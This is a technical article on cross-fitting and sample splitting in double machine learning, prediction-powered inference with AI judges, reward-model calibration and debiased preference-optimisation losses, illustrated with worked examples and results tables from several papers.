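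The other simulation varies both ingredients. It imitates a study of whether eligibility for a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, increases a household's financial assets. Ahrens and colleagues kept the characteristics of 9,915 real households and generated new eligibility and assets from models fitted to the real data, which made the true average effect about $6,889. They then compared three ways of estimating it with random forests. Regression predicts each household's assets with and without eligibility and averages the difference. Weighting uses no outcome model, and instead gives more weight to households whose eligibility status was unlikely given their characteristics. The orthogonal estimator combines the two:

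$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\Big[\hat\ell(1,X_i)-\hat\ell(0,X_i)+\hat\alpha_i\big(Y_i-\hat\ell(D_i,X_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat\ell(1,X_i)$ and $\hat\ell(0,X_i)$ are the predicted assets with and without eligibility. The weight $\hat\alpha_i$ is one over the estimated probability of eligibility for eligible households, and negative one over the estimated probability of ineligibility for the rest. The last part of the formula is a correction term that averages the weighted gaps between real outcomes and predictions. Prediction-powered inference adds the same kind of term to an AI judge's ratings.

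| Estimator | Cross-fitted | Average bias | Standard deviation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | yes | $47 | $627 | 94.5% |
| Orthogonal | no | $142 | $619 | 91.1% |
| Regression | yes | $595 | $606 | 83.4% |
| Regression | no | $644 | $605 | 81.5% |
| Weighting | yes | $756 | $842 | 85.1% |
| Weighting | no | $747 | $837 | 85.3% |

Cross-fitting barely improved the regression and weighting estimators. It made each prediction independent of the household's own noise, but the forests' predictions were still systematically off, and that error carried directly into the estimates. Most of the improvement here came from orthogonality, which did not help in the instrument simulation without cross-fitting. Neither can replace the other, because orthogonality protects against prediction errors that would also occur on new data, while cross-fitting protects against those caused only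 by reusing the training data.

Without cross-fitting, the orthogonal estimator's main problem was its standard errors. If Ahrens and colleagues had built its confidence intervals from the true spread of its estimates, coverage would have been 94.5%, almost the same as with cross-fitting. In-sample fitting can make residuals too small, which makes an estimate look more precise than it is. The confidence interval can then be too narrow even when the estimate itself is nearly right.

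### How accurate the nuisance models must be

The usual sufficient condition for the product of the nuisance models' errors to become negligible relative to the sampling error is that each model's root-mean-square error falls faster than $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 items, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1. The product of two errors of that size is 0.01, which equals $1/\sqrt n$, the scale of the sampling error.

This rate is much easier to reach than the $n^{-1/2}$ that a correctly specified regression with a few parameters achieves, but reaching it is not guaranteed. Ahrens and colleagues warn that the known guarantees for forests, neural networks and the lasso rest on strong assumptions, and may not hold for off-the-shelf versions. If a function has many inputs and no simplifying structure, no known method reaches the required rate.

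Cross-fitting does not provide this accuracy, as *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) notes. In *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026) simulated a case where it was missing, with complicated relationships and 1,200 observations. Cross-fitting raised the coverage of a random-forest estimate from 14% to 47%. The standard errors were then about right, but the estimate was still 19% off. For most of the learners they tried, coverage tended to get worse as the sample grew, because the intervals narrowed faster than the bias shrank.

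### When splitting is unnecessary

Before double machine learning, statisticians usually justified in-sample fitting by restricting the model. If the set of functions it can choose from is simple enough (a requirement called a Donsker condition), none of them can follow the noise closely, and the overfitting term vanishes as the sample grows. A regression with a small, fixed number of coefficients meets this condition, but Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that a linear model whose number of inputs grows with the sample generally does not. They illustrate the benefit of splitting with a lasso that must choose the $s$ useful instruments from a long list. Without splitting, the theory requires $s^2$ to be much smaller than $n$, but with splitting only $s$ has to be. With 10,000 observations, this means far fewer than 100 useful instruments without splitting and far fewer than 10,000 with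 it.

Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern (2022), in *Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators*, restrict the training procedure instead of the model. Their condition limits how much the quantities the model feeds into the estimate can change when one training item is replaced with a fresh one and the model is refit. If this change shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, both at the replaced item and at new items, splitting is unnecessary. They also construct a case in which the change at new items is exactly of order $1/\sqrt n$ and the argument fails, so the condition cannot be relaxed in general.

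Their main example is bagging, which means training many models on random subsamples and averaging their predictions. Each model here predicts by copying the label of the nearest item in its subsample. A training item's nearest neighbour is itself whenever the subsample contains it, so its own label has a weight of $m/n$ in its own averaged prediction, where $m$ is the subsample size. For this to fall faster than $1/\sqrt n$, $m$ must grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$, which is exactly the condition they prove. Their simulations with 1,000 items and one control variable gave these results:

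| Subsample size | Weight of own label | Coverage without splitting | Coverage with two folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 94.6% | 92.2% |
| 534 | 53% | 88.3% | 84.9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 81.7% |

With small subsamples, the unsplit estimate was better because its nuisance models trained on twice as much data. With subsamples of 1,000, each model memorised its training data, so all the residuals were zero and the estimate was off by 0.5 every time.

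The middle row is surprising because the average bias was only 0.001, even though a weight of 53% badly breaks the condition. The same method probably overfitted the outcome and the treatment equally, shrinking both sets of residuals by the same factor, which cancels when one is regressed on the other. A team can't count on this, since the two models will often overfit by different amounts.

Chen and Chiang (2026) question sample splitting as a default in *Cross-Fitting-Free Debiased Machine Learning with Multiway Dependence*. They study data grouped in two ways at once, such as sales by firm and by market. With 25 firms in 25 markets, there are 625 observations but the effective sample size is 25. In one simulation of that size, splitting the data into two folds raised the standard deviation of a lasso-based estimate from 0.24 to 24.8. Preference data can have the same structure, with many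 comparisons for each prompt and from each labeller.

The results for neural networks in the same simulation were less discouraging. Coverage was 89.1% without cross-fitting and 98.1% with four folds, which is too cautious but safer. The standard deviation also fell slightly, from 0.20 to 0.17, but computing took 37 times as long.

The result also depends on how the data are randomly split into folds. Ahrens and colleagues used five different random splits to estimate the effect of a hospital stay on medical spending in a group of 176 treated and 228 untreated people. The estimates ranged from $3,204 to $3,486, a difference of about 30% of the standard error. They recommend repeating the procedure with several splits, reporting the median estimate, and including the variation between splits in the standard error.

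### Is a fine-tuned language model stable enough?

The closest counterpart in AI training is estimating a single number, such as the average human rating of a policy's answers, with the help of a reward model. The reward model is then a nuisance function, and the theorems can limit how much its errors bias the estimated average. They do not guarantee that the reward model itself is accurate, and cross-fitting the average does not remove any noise from the scores that the policy trains on.

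The team could skip splitting only if the reward model were stable, meaning that replacing a comparison in the training data barely changes the model's prediction for that comparison. With 10,000 comparisons, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01, so the change should be clearly less than one percentage point. A reward model that has memorised its comparisons after three epochs, as in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, is far less stable than that. If it gives the recorded winner a 95% chance, reversing the label before training would lower that to about 5%. This 90-point change would not shrink with more data as long as the model kept memorising.

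Training for a single epoch is a harder case because each comparison affects the model through only one update, which later updates may partly undo. Chen and colleagues note that some models trained by stochastic gradient descent, the family of methods used to train neural networks, satisfy the condition, but they did not test a fine-tuned language model. A developer could roughly estimate a label's influence by applying Efron's covariance formula to the training loss. A label that can only be 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so if the loss on training labels and on fresh labels differed by just 0.02, reversing a label would move its own score difference by at least 0.08 on average. That is a change of up to about 2 percentage points in predicted preference, which is too much for 10,000 comparisons. One such measurement can't show whether the condition holds, because the condition concerns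 how fast the influence shrinks as the dataset grows.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from Weckstein and colleagues, who tested TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. It reads a new table's labelled rows as context and makes predictions without changing its weights. With 200 rows, it ranked a random treated person above a random untreated one at least 95% of the time when their labels were in its context, but only 70 to 72% of the time when they were not. In the simpler of two scenarios, coverage was 66% without cross-fitting and about 94% with it. With 1,200 rows and four variables, the problem nearly disappeared. Coverage was 94% without cross-fitting, and cross-fitting made the intervals wider than necessary. But with 1,000 rows and 80 variables, the model memorised the treatment labels again. Pre-training evidently doesn't prevent memorisation,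 which depends on how much data there is relative to the number of variables. A language model reads far more than 80 variables in an answer, but the comparison is only suggestive because fine-tuning works differently from reading examples in context.

Bagging would guarantee stability, but with 10,000 comparisons, each reward model in the ensemble could train on fewer than 100, which no developer would accept. Five-fold cross-fitting requires five training runs, each on 8,000 comparisons, and is the better choice unless a developer has shown that the reward model barely responds to its own training labels.

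## Calibrating an AI judge on the labels used to correct it

An AI judge can rate thousands of responses cheaply, but its average rating may be far from the one people would give. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 AI judges, built from a handful of language models with different prompts and fine-tuning, with workers experienced in the relevant occupations. Both groups rated the same AI-written responses to workplace tasks on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant usable without edits. The workers accepted 61.1% of the responses. The judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, although all 33 ranked responses better than chance.

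A few human labels are enough to correct an average like this, using the same kind of correction term as in double machine learning. But fitting the judge to those labels first can make the correction fail.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. It averages the judge's ratings over many unlabelled answers and adds a correction term from a few labelled ones:

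$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)$$

Here $f(X)$ is the judge's rating of answer $X$, the $\tilde X_j$ are the $N$ unlabelled answers, and the $Y_i$ are human labels for $n$ other answers.

If the judge does not depend on these labels and both sets of answers are random samples from the same source, the judge's ratings have the same expected average on both sets. These averages cancel, leaving the expected human label. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that under these conditions the estimate is unbiased at any sample size, however bad the judge is, although a bad judge makes it noisier.

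Suppose people would accept 70% of a model's answers. The judge accepts 95% of the answers people would accept and 45% of those they would reject, or 80% overall. The correction term then averages −0.10, which brings the average estimate back to 0.70. With 10,000 unlabelled and 500 labelled answers, the variance formula in the same paper gives a standard error of 0.0183, compared with 0.0205 for the 500 human labels alone. Adding the judge therefore reduces the standard error about as much as adding 125 human labels would.

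### A judge that has already seen the labels

Now suppose the developer first fine-tunes the judge on the same 500 labels. The judge memorises them, so it agrees with people on every labelled answer, but it still accepts 80% of new answers. The correction term is therefore 0, and the estimate stays at 0.80.

The confidence interval is wrong as well. The usual formula estimates the correction's uncertainty from the spread of the 500 residuals, which are all zero. Only the sampling noise from the 10,000 unlabelled answers remains, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.79 to 0.81. This interval is less than a quarter as wide as it should be and lies far above 0.70.

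The developer would have done better to ignore the judge. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \Big(\text{judge's average on unlabelled answers} - \text{judge's average on labelled answers}\Big)$$

The human average $\bar Y$ is unbiased regardless of the judge. If the judge was fixed in advance, the bracket averages zero and only adjusts for chance differences between the two sets of answers. With the memorising judge, the bracket averages 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, which adds the judge's entire error back to the correct human average.

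Even partial memorisation biases the estimate. If fine-tuning closes 60% of the gap on the labelled answers and none of it on new ones, the correction term averages −0.04 and the estimate averages 0.76. This is another case of own-observation bias, here in an estimate of how good a model's answers are.

### Isotonic calibration makes the correction zero

Calibration is a milder way of fitting a judge to labels, and easier to overlook. A common method is isotonic regression, which replaces the judge's scores with the values that best fit the human ratings without ever falling as the judge's score rises. Suppose the judge scores five answers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and people rate them 6, 5, 7, 9 and 8. The first two ratings and the last two are in the wrong order, so the method averages each pair and returns 5.5, 5.5, 7, 8.5 and 8.5.

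The human ratings and the calibrated values both add up to 35. The two sums always match, because each calibrated value is the average of the ratings it replaces. If an evaluator computes the correction term on the same five answers, the term is exactly zero.

The appendix of *Right Order, Wrong Scale* contains the clearest documented instance of this in work on AI judges. Lyu and Thompson note that fitting and checking an isotonic calibrator on the same rows makes the correction term zero by construction and overstates efficiency, the precision gained by using the judge. The residuals are too small because the calibrated values follow some of the noise in the ratings. Lyu and Thompson give no figures for calibration done this way, so the size of the overstatement is unknown.

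They reported a cross-fitted version instead. The test data contained 4,501 ratings of responses to 515 tasks. In each repetition they revealed the ratings for a random 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the tasks and hid the rest. They cross-fitted the calibrator over five folds of the revealed tasks, and for the hidden responses they averaged the predictions of the five calibrators. They ran 500 repetitions for each condition, using three judges and a simple model that looks only at which words a response contains. The results for the average rating were:

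| Predictor | Bias before correction (points) | Largest bias after correction | Coverage of 95% intervals | Interval width (human labels alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen, rating responses singly | +1.21 | 0.006 | 95–96% | 1.02–1.06 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, rating responses together | −0.65 | 0.004 | 95–97% | 1.04–1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.41 | 0.013 | 94–98% | 1.07–1.12 |
| Word-based model | −0.05 | 0.009 | 94–96% | 1.04–1.09 |

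Including the estimates of the share of acceptable responses, coverage ranged from 92% to 98%. Cross-fitting therefore gave nearly unbiased estimates with roughly honest intervals. (The Qwen judges had been through fine-tuning, but on other tasks and other workers' ratings.)

The judges themselves contributed almost nothing. Every interval was wider than the one from human labels alone, partly because Lyu and Thompson added a rough allowance for uncertainty in the calibrator. The estimates also varied between repetitions about as much as the human-only estimates did. After calibration, the best judge explained only 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings, so even an ideal linear correction could reduce the standard deviation of the estimate by at most $1-\sqrt{1-0.085}$, or 4.3%. If an in-sample analysis of these judges had shown a much larger gain, most of it would have been an artefact.

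Removing the average bias is also weak evidence that a judge is any good. In a separate test, cross-validated calibration brought the average of every judge with nearly complete data to within 0.003 points of the workers' average. Ignoring the judge and predicting the average rating from the other folds for every response did just as well.

A correct average rating does not guarantee a correct acceptance rate either. When Lyu and Thompson counted how many calibrated ratings reached 7, the median error in the acceptance rate was 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating ratings pulls them towards the middle, so too few reached 7. Directly calibrating the probability of acceptance reduced the error to 0.1 points or less.

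### Platt's warning about training scores

The danger of calibrating on training data was known well before language models. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, wanted to turn a classifier's scores into probabilities by fitting an S-shaped curve:

$$P(Y=1 \mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Here $s$ is the score, and the data determine $a$ and $b$. Platt warned against fitting this curve to the scores of the classifier's own training examples, because training distorts those scores. A support vector machine, the type of classifier he studied, forces some training examples to score exactly 1 or −1, which new examples rarely do. A curve fitted to such scores describes how reliable the classifier is on examples it has already seen.

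The same reasoning applies to a reward model. Suppose it ranks every training comparison correctly but only 70% of new ones. If a developer calibrates it on the training comparisons to remove overconfidence, the overconfidence gets worse. The loss keeps falling as $a$ grows, so the fitted curve pushes every probability towards 0 or 1, however small the difference in score.

Platt offered two remedies. One is to keep some data out of the classifier's training and fit the curve on that data. The other is to use three-fold cross-validation and fit one curve to all the out-of-fold scores. The final classifier can then train on all the data.

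Researchers who calibrate AI judges still use separate labels for fitting and auditing. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) divided the 40 items in each of eight subject areas into 24 for fitting and 16 for auditing. They also derived a statistical test that can show a calibration has failed in a new area. The test's guarantee holds only if the calibrators do not depend on the audit labels. A team that uses labels to choose between calibrators must either take them from a separate split or list the candidates in advance so that the test can allow for all of them.

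### Holding out both steps

Platt's cross-validation keeps the classifier's overfitting to its training labels from affecting the calibration curve, but it doesn't keep label reuse from affecting a correction term computed afterwards. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026) point out in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* that fitting one calibrator to pooled out-of-fold predictions still uses every label. The calibrated score for answer $i$ therefore depends on that answer's label, even though the uncalibrated score was computed without it.

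For exact unbiasedness, both the judge and the calibrator must exclude the fold they are applied to. The cross-fitted estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[Y_i + c\,\big(\bar q^{(-k)} - q^{(-k)}(X_i)\big)\Big], \qquad c=\frac{N}{n+N}$$

where $k$ is the fold containing answer $i$, $q^{(-k)}$ is a calibrated judge built entirely without that fold, and $\bar q^{(-k)}$ is its average over the unlabelled answers. With five folds, a team could train the judge on three, calibrate it on the fourth, correct it on the fifth, and rotate. Each judge would then train on 60% of the labels instead of the 80% it would get without a separate calibration fold.

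Van der Laan and van der Laan also give an exact formula for the bias when one calibrator uses all the labels. It is $-c$ times the expected gap between the calibrated judge's average on the labelled answers and its average on new ones. The same algebra covers the memorising judge. Its average is 0.70 on the labelled answers and 0.80 on new ones, and $c$ is 10,000/10,500, so the bias is +0.095. (It is slightly below 0.10 because this version of the method also averages the judge's scores over the labelled answers.)

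### When the same labels can do both jobs

This bias can be negligible. Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that if the judge's scores are fixed in advance, linear or isotonic calibration on the whole labelled set, without splitting it, gives valid estimates and confidence intervals as the number of labels grows. A linear calibrator has only two parameters. An isotonic one is more flexible, but it must give equal scores equal values and cannot reverse the judge's ordering. Neither is flexible enough to memorise a large set of noisy labels, whereas a fine-tuned language model may be.

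For isotonic calibration with $n$ labels and plentiful unlabelled answers, the remaining error is at most of order $n^{-2/3}$, while sampling error is of order $n^{-1/2}$. With 1,000 labels, these rates are 0.010 and 0.032. The ratio of the first to the second shrinks only as $n^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as many labels.

This is consistent with Lyu and Thompson. The correction term is exactly zero in both papers, but a zero can arise in two ways. Suppose a fixed judge accepts 80% of all answers when people accept 70%. Calibration lowers its average to 0.70 on the labelled answers, and because the same adjustment applies to every answer, its average on the unlabelled ones also falls to about 0.70. The correction term is zero because calibration has already corrected the average. With the memorising judge, the average fell only on the labelled answers. An evaluator can't tell these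 cases apart from the correction term, because it is zero in both.

Lyu and Thompson's complaint about efficiency concerns finite samples, and the two papers agree about finite samples. In van der Laan and van der Laan's simulations with 400 labels, the 95% intervals from linear, smooth and isotonic calibration contained the truth 91% to 93% of the time. With 20 labels, the isotonic intervals contained it only 81% to 87% of the time. Recomputing the calibrator for each label without that label raised this to between 91% and 93%.

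Leaving out each label did little to improve the estimates themselves. Across 14 simulated settings, it reduced the typical error of isotonic calibration in only one, and that of linear calibration by at most 2%. The main benefit of holding out labels was more accurate interval coverage. The theorem also assumes independent labels, but Lyu and Thompson's ratings were grouped by task, with about nine in each group on average. An evaluator with a fixed judge and thousands of independent labels can reasonably calibrate on all of them, but one with few or grouped labels should cross-fit.

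The same applies to PPI++, a popular refinement that multiplies the bracket in the rearranged formula by a weight $\lambda$ so that a poor judge counts for less. Chen, Lu and colleagues note that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight that does not depend on the labels. In practice, evaluators usually choose the weight using the same labels. Van der Laan and van der Laan show that, if the weight can take any value, the result is equivalent to linear calibration in large samples. Tuning one weight therefore reuses the labels only slightly, and the effect shrinks as labels accumulate.

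### A test on reward-model scores

Van der Laan and van der Laan also tested their methods on published scores from several reward models. They estimated how often people preferred each language model in a set, using a few human comparisons and many scored ones. For each of 200 random splits, they hid most of the human labels and computed the estimates.

With 100 labels, the mean squared error was 0.0014 for human labels alone and 0.495 for plain prediction-powered inference. The typical error rose from about 0.04 to 0.70, on a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. Plain prediction-powered inference is unbiased here, but reward-model scores have arbitrary units, which can make the estimate very noisy. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 10, their average over 100 labelled comparisons has a standard error of 1. The error increased most for the reward models Skywork and Athene, and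 much less for ArmoRM.

Linear calibration on the same 100 labels removed the problem. The error fell to 2.4% below the error from human labels alone, and 90% intervals covered the truth 91% of the time. On a second benchmark, where the label recorded which of two answers was correct, the error was 9.8% lower than with human labels alone. So calibrating and estimating with the same labels worked well on real reward models, although the gain over using human labels alone was modest. The analysis treats the scores as fixed, which would be wrong for any reward model that had trained on the benchmark's comparisons.

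Cross-fitting also can't help if the calibration comes from answers unlike the ones being judged. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used one calibration to compare two language models on biology questions. The judges were much better at spotting errors in one model's answers than in the other's, so the shared calibration produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Memorised labels played no part in this error, and the remedy is to collect labels for each model.

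### Training the judge on the labels

Some evaluators have no suitable judge and must train one on their few labels. Zrnic and Candès (2024) developed cross-prediction for this case. It cross-fits the judge, training it several times with a different fold of the labels held out each time, and computes the correction term from the errors on the held-out labels. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) note in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* that cross-prediction requires enough labels to train a good model from scratch. They start from a model trained on other data and use the labels only to adapt it, again with cross-fitting.

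Their proof shows that the method is unbiased even though the predictions for unlabelled answers average all the fold models, most of which were trained on any given label. The estimate equals an average of one estimate per fold. Within each, a single model predicts the unlabelled answers and supplies the correction, which uses only labels that model was not trained on. Each fold's estimate is therefore unbiased, and so is their average.

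Vadlamani and colleagues compared the original model with its adapted version on several tasks, which shows how much of the gain came from starting with a good model. The figures are mean squared errors, scaled so that the error from human labels alone is 1. The original model uses PPI++, and the last column combines the original and adapted models with a separate weight for each.

| Quantity estimated | Labels | Original model | Adapted, cross-fitted | Separate weights |
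|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average income, census data | 200 | 0.613 | 0.578 | 0.581 |
| Average hourly bicycle rentals | 100 | 0.211 | 0.140 | 0.139 |
| Strength of six AI systems, GPT-4 as judge | 500 | 0.932 | 0.987 | 0.933 |
| Strength of 20 language models, Llama 3 8B as judge | 500 | 0.996 | 1.063 | 0.965 |

For income, nearly all the improvement came from the original model, and adaptation changed the variance of the residuals by only a few percent. The bicycle model had trained on data from 2011, when ridership was lower, and predicted an average of 150 rentals an hour in 2012, when the true average was 235. Its errors also varied with the weather and the calendar. Adaptation could learn that pattern, and it roughly halved the variance of the residuals.

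Adapting the AI judges did not help in the same way. With 500 labels, the adapted Llama judge gave a larger error than human labels alone, and the adapted GPT-4 judge did worse than the original. Separate weights removed most of the added error by letting the method rely less on a poorly adapted judge. Cross-fitting avoids underestimating a judge's errors by measuring them on labels it has not seen, but it does not make a few hundred labels enough to improve the judge.

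The comparison has no version that adapts and corrects on the same labels, so it does not measure how much bias cross-fitting avoided. Vadlamani and colleagues also tried a single split, using half the labels for adaptation and half for correction, but left it out of the main results because it performed poorly.

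## Correcting AI-generated preference labels with human labels already trained on

A team might pay people to label a quarter of the comparisons its policy trains on and have an AI model (the labeller) label the rest. The AI labels will have systematic errors, which the team can correct using the human labels. A similar correction can be applied to an average rating, but here it applies to the training loss, which is used to update the policy at every step. If the correction fails, the policy learns some of the labeller's bias, and the team can't detect this from the training loss.

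### A correction inside the loss

Much of the work on this problem builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Instead, the policy supplies the scores itself:

$$\text{score of } y=\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the same probability before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. An answer therefore scores highly if training has made it more likely. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a predicted preference $p$, and the policy trains on the same loss as a reward model.

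An earlier method, Diffusion-DPO, adapts this approach to image generators, where the score depends on how much better the model has become at removing noise from an image. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, added a correction for AI labels to it. They had human labels for 1,250 pairs of images and only AI labels for another 3,750. If $n$ and $N$ are these two numbers, $z_i$ is a human label and $\hat z_i$ an AI label, their debiased loss is

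$$\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{\text{all pairs}}\ell(p_i,\hat z_i)+\frac1n\sum_{\text{human-labelled}}\big[\ell(p_i,z_i)-\ell(p_i,\hat z_i)\big]$$

where $\ell(p,z)=-z\log p-(1-z)\log(1-p)$. The policy trains on AI labels everywhere, and the bracket corrects for the difference the human labels make. Since $\ell$ is linear in the label, everything combines into one ordinary loss with an altered target. For pairs without a human label, the target is the AI label. For the others it is

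$$w_i=\hat z_i+\frac{n+N}{n}\,(z_i-\hat z_i)$$

With 1,250 human-labelled pairs and 3,750 unlabelled ones, the factor is 4. If a person preferred the first image (a label of 1) and the labeller gave it a 60% chance, the target $w$ is 0.60 + 4 × 0.40 = 2.2. This still works as a training signal, even though a probability can't exceed 1, because training changes the score difference in proportion to $w-p$. Multiplying the correction by 4 makes up for the 3,750 pairs that have no human label.

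Suppose people prefer the first image in 70% of pairs and the AI labeller prefers it in 80%. The average target is 0.80 on the AI-only pairs and 0.80 + 4 × (0.70 − 0.80) = 0.40 on the human-labelled pairs. The average across all 5,000 pairs is then 0.70, which equals the human rate.

### When the labeller has seen the human labels

Now suppose the team first fine-tuned the labeller on the same 1,250 human labels, and it memorised them. It gives the preferred image a 98% chance instead of 60%, so the target is 0.98 + 4 × 0.02 = 1.06. The correction is almost zero, although the labeller may be no better on the other 3,750 pairs.

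With complete memorisation, the average target is 0.70 on the human-labelled pairs and still 0.80 on the rest, or 0.775 overall, so three quarters of the labeller's error remains. The loss is then identical to the loss from pooling the human and AI labels without correction.

Pham and colleagues' convergence theorem requires the labeller to have trained on data independent of the policy's training data. They write that self-training, in which the policy labels pairs for itself, breaks this assumption, and that the corrections "will overfit to 0, providing no signal for correction". They call this an intuition and do not report the size of the correction during training. Algebraically, a memorised label removes the correction, but how much of the correction disappears in practice has not been measured.

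Their version of self-training also rounds the policy's predictions to 0 or 1. The correction on a pair therefore disappears as soon as the policy gives the right image more than a 50% chance, well before it has memorised anything. (Without rounding, the AI labels would simply repeat the policy's current predictions. The unlabelled pairs would then exert almost no push, and the method would reduce to ordinary training on the human labels.)

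Pham and colleagues considered using half of the human labels to train a labeller and the other half to correct it. They rejected this because both models would have too few labels. Five-fold cross-fitting would reduce this shortage, since each labeller would train on 1,000 of the 1,250 human-labelled pairs and all 1,250 could still supply corrections.

### Comparing three labellers

The closest test is an experiment with three sources of AI labels. One is self-training. The others are two existing models, CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text, and Qwen, a language model that accepts images. Neither had trained on these human labels. Pham and colleagues trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, on two datasets. They scored the results with PickScore, a reward model trained on human comparisons of images. Each cell gives the score from ordinary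 DPO on the mixed labels, the score with the debiased loss, and the gain.

| Dataset | Generator | Self-training | CLIP | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiFA-5K | SD 1.5 | 21.79 → 21.84 (+0.05) | 21.46 → 21.90 (+0.44) | 21.71 → 21.91 (+0.20) |
| FiFA-5K | SDXL | 22.60 → 22.62 (+0.02) | 22.50 → 22.57 (+0.07) | 22.61 → 22.83 (+0.22) |
| HPDv2 | SD 1.5 | 21.60 → 21.65 (+0.05) | 21.53 → 21.60 (+0.07) | 21.69 → 21.66 (−0.03) |
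| HPDv2 | SDXL | 22.50 → 22.52 (+0.02) | 22.45 → 22.44 (−0.01) | 22.52 → 22.55 (+0.03) |

On FiFA-5K, self-training gained the least with both generators, as expected if the correction vanishes. This pattern doesn't hold on HPDv2, where self-training gained more than Qwen with one generator and more than CLIP with the other.

Most of the HPDv2 differences are also too small to interpret. Over 15 runs with different random seeds, the standard deviation of a PickScore was about 0.01, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.015. If those runs repeated the testing but not the training, the real uncertainty is larger.

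Even the FiFA-5K result has another explanation, because the labellers differed in quality as well as independence. A small gain can mean that there was less to correct, not only that the correction vanished. Qwen agreed with people on about 80% of pairs and CLIP on only about 50%, no better than guessing. With the smaller generator, CLIP's labels had done the most damage, which left the most to repair. By another measure, HPSv2, self-training again gained least on FiFA-5K with that generator, but it finished with the highest score of the three (27.92, against 27.77 for CLIP and 27.80 for Qwen).

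Two other results suggest that removing the labeller's bias was not the only thing improving the scores. Training the smaller generator on the 1,250 human labels alone gave 21.76. Adding CLIP labels that agreed with people at chance level, 50% of the time, and using the debiased loss gave 21.90, slightly above the 21.88 from 5,000 human labels. When Pham and colleagues instead made AI labels by flipping a random 20% of the human ones, the debiased loss reached only 21.72, even though these labels agreed with people 80% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to the outcome, which makes it still harder to attribute any difference to independence.

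A cleaner experiment would use one labeller throughout, fine-tune it on the human labels with and without cross-fitting, and record the size of the correction in each case.

### Independence in related methods

In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) developed a similar loss for language models. Their debiased DPO allows the human-labelled answers to come from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. It weights each human-labelled pair by a density ratio, which is the pair's likelihood under one model divided by its likelihood under the other. If this ratio has to be estimated, they split the sample so that the estimate does not depend on the pairs they apply it to.

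Xia and colleagues treat the AI labeller as an outside judge and do not split the sample for it. Their error bound includes a term of order $\sqrt{v\nu/n}$, where $v$ measures the flexibility of the policy, $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge disagrees with people, and $n$ is the number of human labels. With a disagreement rate of 20%, each human label counts as about five in this term. They consider a low rate realistic if the judge has trained on high-quality human preferences, which is reasonable if those preferences are separate from the $n$ labels. If the judge has trained on the same $n$ labels, the disagreement measured on them will be far too low, and a team could conclude that it needs hardly any human labels.

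The experiments do not test that case. In most of them, the AI labels were human labels (or a stronger model's labels used in their place) with 40% flipped at random, and the researchers restored the true label for 20% of pairs. On movie reviews, the policy trained on the mixture beat the starting model 84% of the time. Debiasing raised this to 93%, compared with 96% when all the labels were true. A more realistic test on dialogue used a small language model as the labeller and a larger one in place of people. The two models' labels matched on 62% of pairs. At a low sampling temperature, the win rates were 72% with the mixture, 79% with debiasing and 84% with all true labels.

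Simulating AI labels by flipping human labels at random also makes methods of this kind look better than they are. An individual's label contains noise, and the simulated label keeps that noise whenever it isn't flipped. A real AI judge cannot predict the noise in a particular person's label. The simulated labels therefore carry information from the human labels that the team supposedly doesn't have.

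*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to those of the reference model. The estimate starts from a preference model's predictions and adds a weighted average of the gaps between human labels and those predictions. It is doubly robust, so it converges to the truth if either the preference model or the reference policy is right. The theory assumes that both are independent of the comparisons, and Xu and colleagues recommend sample splitting and cross-fitting when they are not.

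They trained all the preference models in the experiments on the same base model and dataset so that no method had extra information. This is fair to each method, but if a preference model has trained on the policy's own comparisons, its residuals will be too small. For the dialogue task, they kept the reward model from the first epoch because another training method became unstable with overfitted reward models. This probably also limited how far the residuals shrank.

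Their robustness test does not address this problem. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, and with 3,000 comparisons the mean squared error was 0.017, compared with 0.046 when the reference policy was also wrong. But random numbers don't depend on the human labels, and double robustness does not cover a model that has memorised those labels.

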